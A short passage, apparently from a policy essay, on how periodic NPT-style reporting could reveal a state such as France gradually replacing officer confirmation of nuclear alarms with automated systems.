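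A government could therefore still deceive, though it would have to give the same false account to its parliament, its rivals and the NPT parties for years. The procedure would work better against gradual change. A defence ministry might adopt the pledge honestly in 2027 and then automate a little more with each upgrade, until the officer who once checked every alarm only watched a screen. If France said in 2028 that an officer "confirms" each alarm and in 2031 that an officer "supervises" them, Switzerland could ask what had changed. To prepare an answer, French officials would have to find out whether France was still keeping the pledge.
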